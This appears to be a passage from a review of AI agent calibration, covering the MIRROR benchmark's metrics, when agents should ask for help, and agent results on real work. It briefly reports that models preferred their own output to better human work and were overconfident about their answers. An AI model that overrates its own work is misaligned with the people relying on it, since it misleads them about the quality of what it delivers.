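Two of the other measures in MIRROR do not support the conclusions that Wang draws from them. The "MIRROR gap" is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets points on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. This difference does not measure confidence, though Wang interprets it as overconfidence. The "knowing-doing index" is this gap minus the share of weak-subject parts that did not end in a confident failure. Avoiding confident failures therefore makes the index more negative, yet Wang reads a negative value as a sign that a model knows better than it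 acts.

Barkan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, because their models made sensible decisions given their forecasts, but the forecasts were inflated. The results may differ because Barkan's models were told what each contract would earn if they succeeded and lose if they failed, while the models in MIRROR's first two conditions had no instruction about when to hand a part over. To decide whether to answer, a model that is right 45% of the time in a subject needs both that figure and information about how much an error matters. The improvement in the third row fits this explanation, although most of the failures remained.

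The two studies also differ on learning from feedback. In another MIRROR experiment, feedback on earlier answers in a subject had almost no effect on how much most models then bet on that subject relative to an unrelated one. The models that learned from the contracts saw a running total of their profits, which may have made the feedback easier to learn from. MIRROR included only one leading commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its results are weak evidence about current agents.

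Twenty people who took part in a pilot version had no confident failures. But they answered nearly all of the questions in the first experiment correctly, so they had few weaknesses to recognise.

### Asking for help

Asking for help is worthwhile under the same rule as a search, when the expected improvement is larger than the cost. If a helper is right with probability *h*, and an interruption costs as much as a fraction *k* of a right answer, an agent with a probability *p* of being right should ask when

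*p* < *h* − *k*

If a helper is right 80% of the time and asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 70%. An overconfident agent will ask too rarely, as some models did in Ackerman's Delegate Game.

MIRROR's software handed tasks over to people too often. The models would have failed 61.3% of those tasks, so nearly two in five handovers were unnecessary. Each unnecessary handover takes up a person's time, and people who receive too many may stop checking them carefully.

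Wang also compared handing over whole subjects with handing over individual questions on which the model was unsure. With the same number of handovers, the first method cut confident failures in weak subjects to zero, and the second cut them to about 32%. The comparison is biased towards the first method, which hands over the same subjects that the measure counts. Subject scores can also be a poor guide. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that accuracy varied greatly even between tasks that used the same data, and that expertise in the subject did not explain the variation.

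A score from before the task can't reflect anything that goes wrong during it either. The agent with the bridge table might be generally good at finding dates and still need help with the archive. To ask for useful help, it also has to know what caused the problem. A user can act at once on a request for a password, but a user told only that 60 dates are missing would have to find out why.

### Agents on real work

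Agents still have trouble judging and improving their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) found that all six models tested fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on every task, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and tended to reuse existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference may be connected to their reliance on first attempts, since a model that rates its draft above a better version is unlikely to revise it. Having the model compare several drafts also won't solve the problem if it chooses its own over a better one.

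The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that called for judgement. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. However, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, so the scores leave out some work that models can already do.

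Agents complete many long tasks, which would be difficult if they could not recover from mistakes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Suppose such a task takes 100 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it. An agent that never repaired an error would need an error rate below 0.8% per step to succeed 46% of the time. An agent that made an error on 5% of steps could do equally well if it noticed and repaired about 85% of them. We can't tell from the success rate alone which case is closer to the truth, but agents that write and run code usually meet many errors. The same agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference (running a trained model).

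AI agents' success rate on freelance work is also rising, from a much lower level. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work on each project with a professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

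Agents have improved much faster at the strategy game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty level. A player sees the result of each fight immediately, whereas an agent designing a building for a client has to judge for itself whether the drawing is good enough to send.
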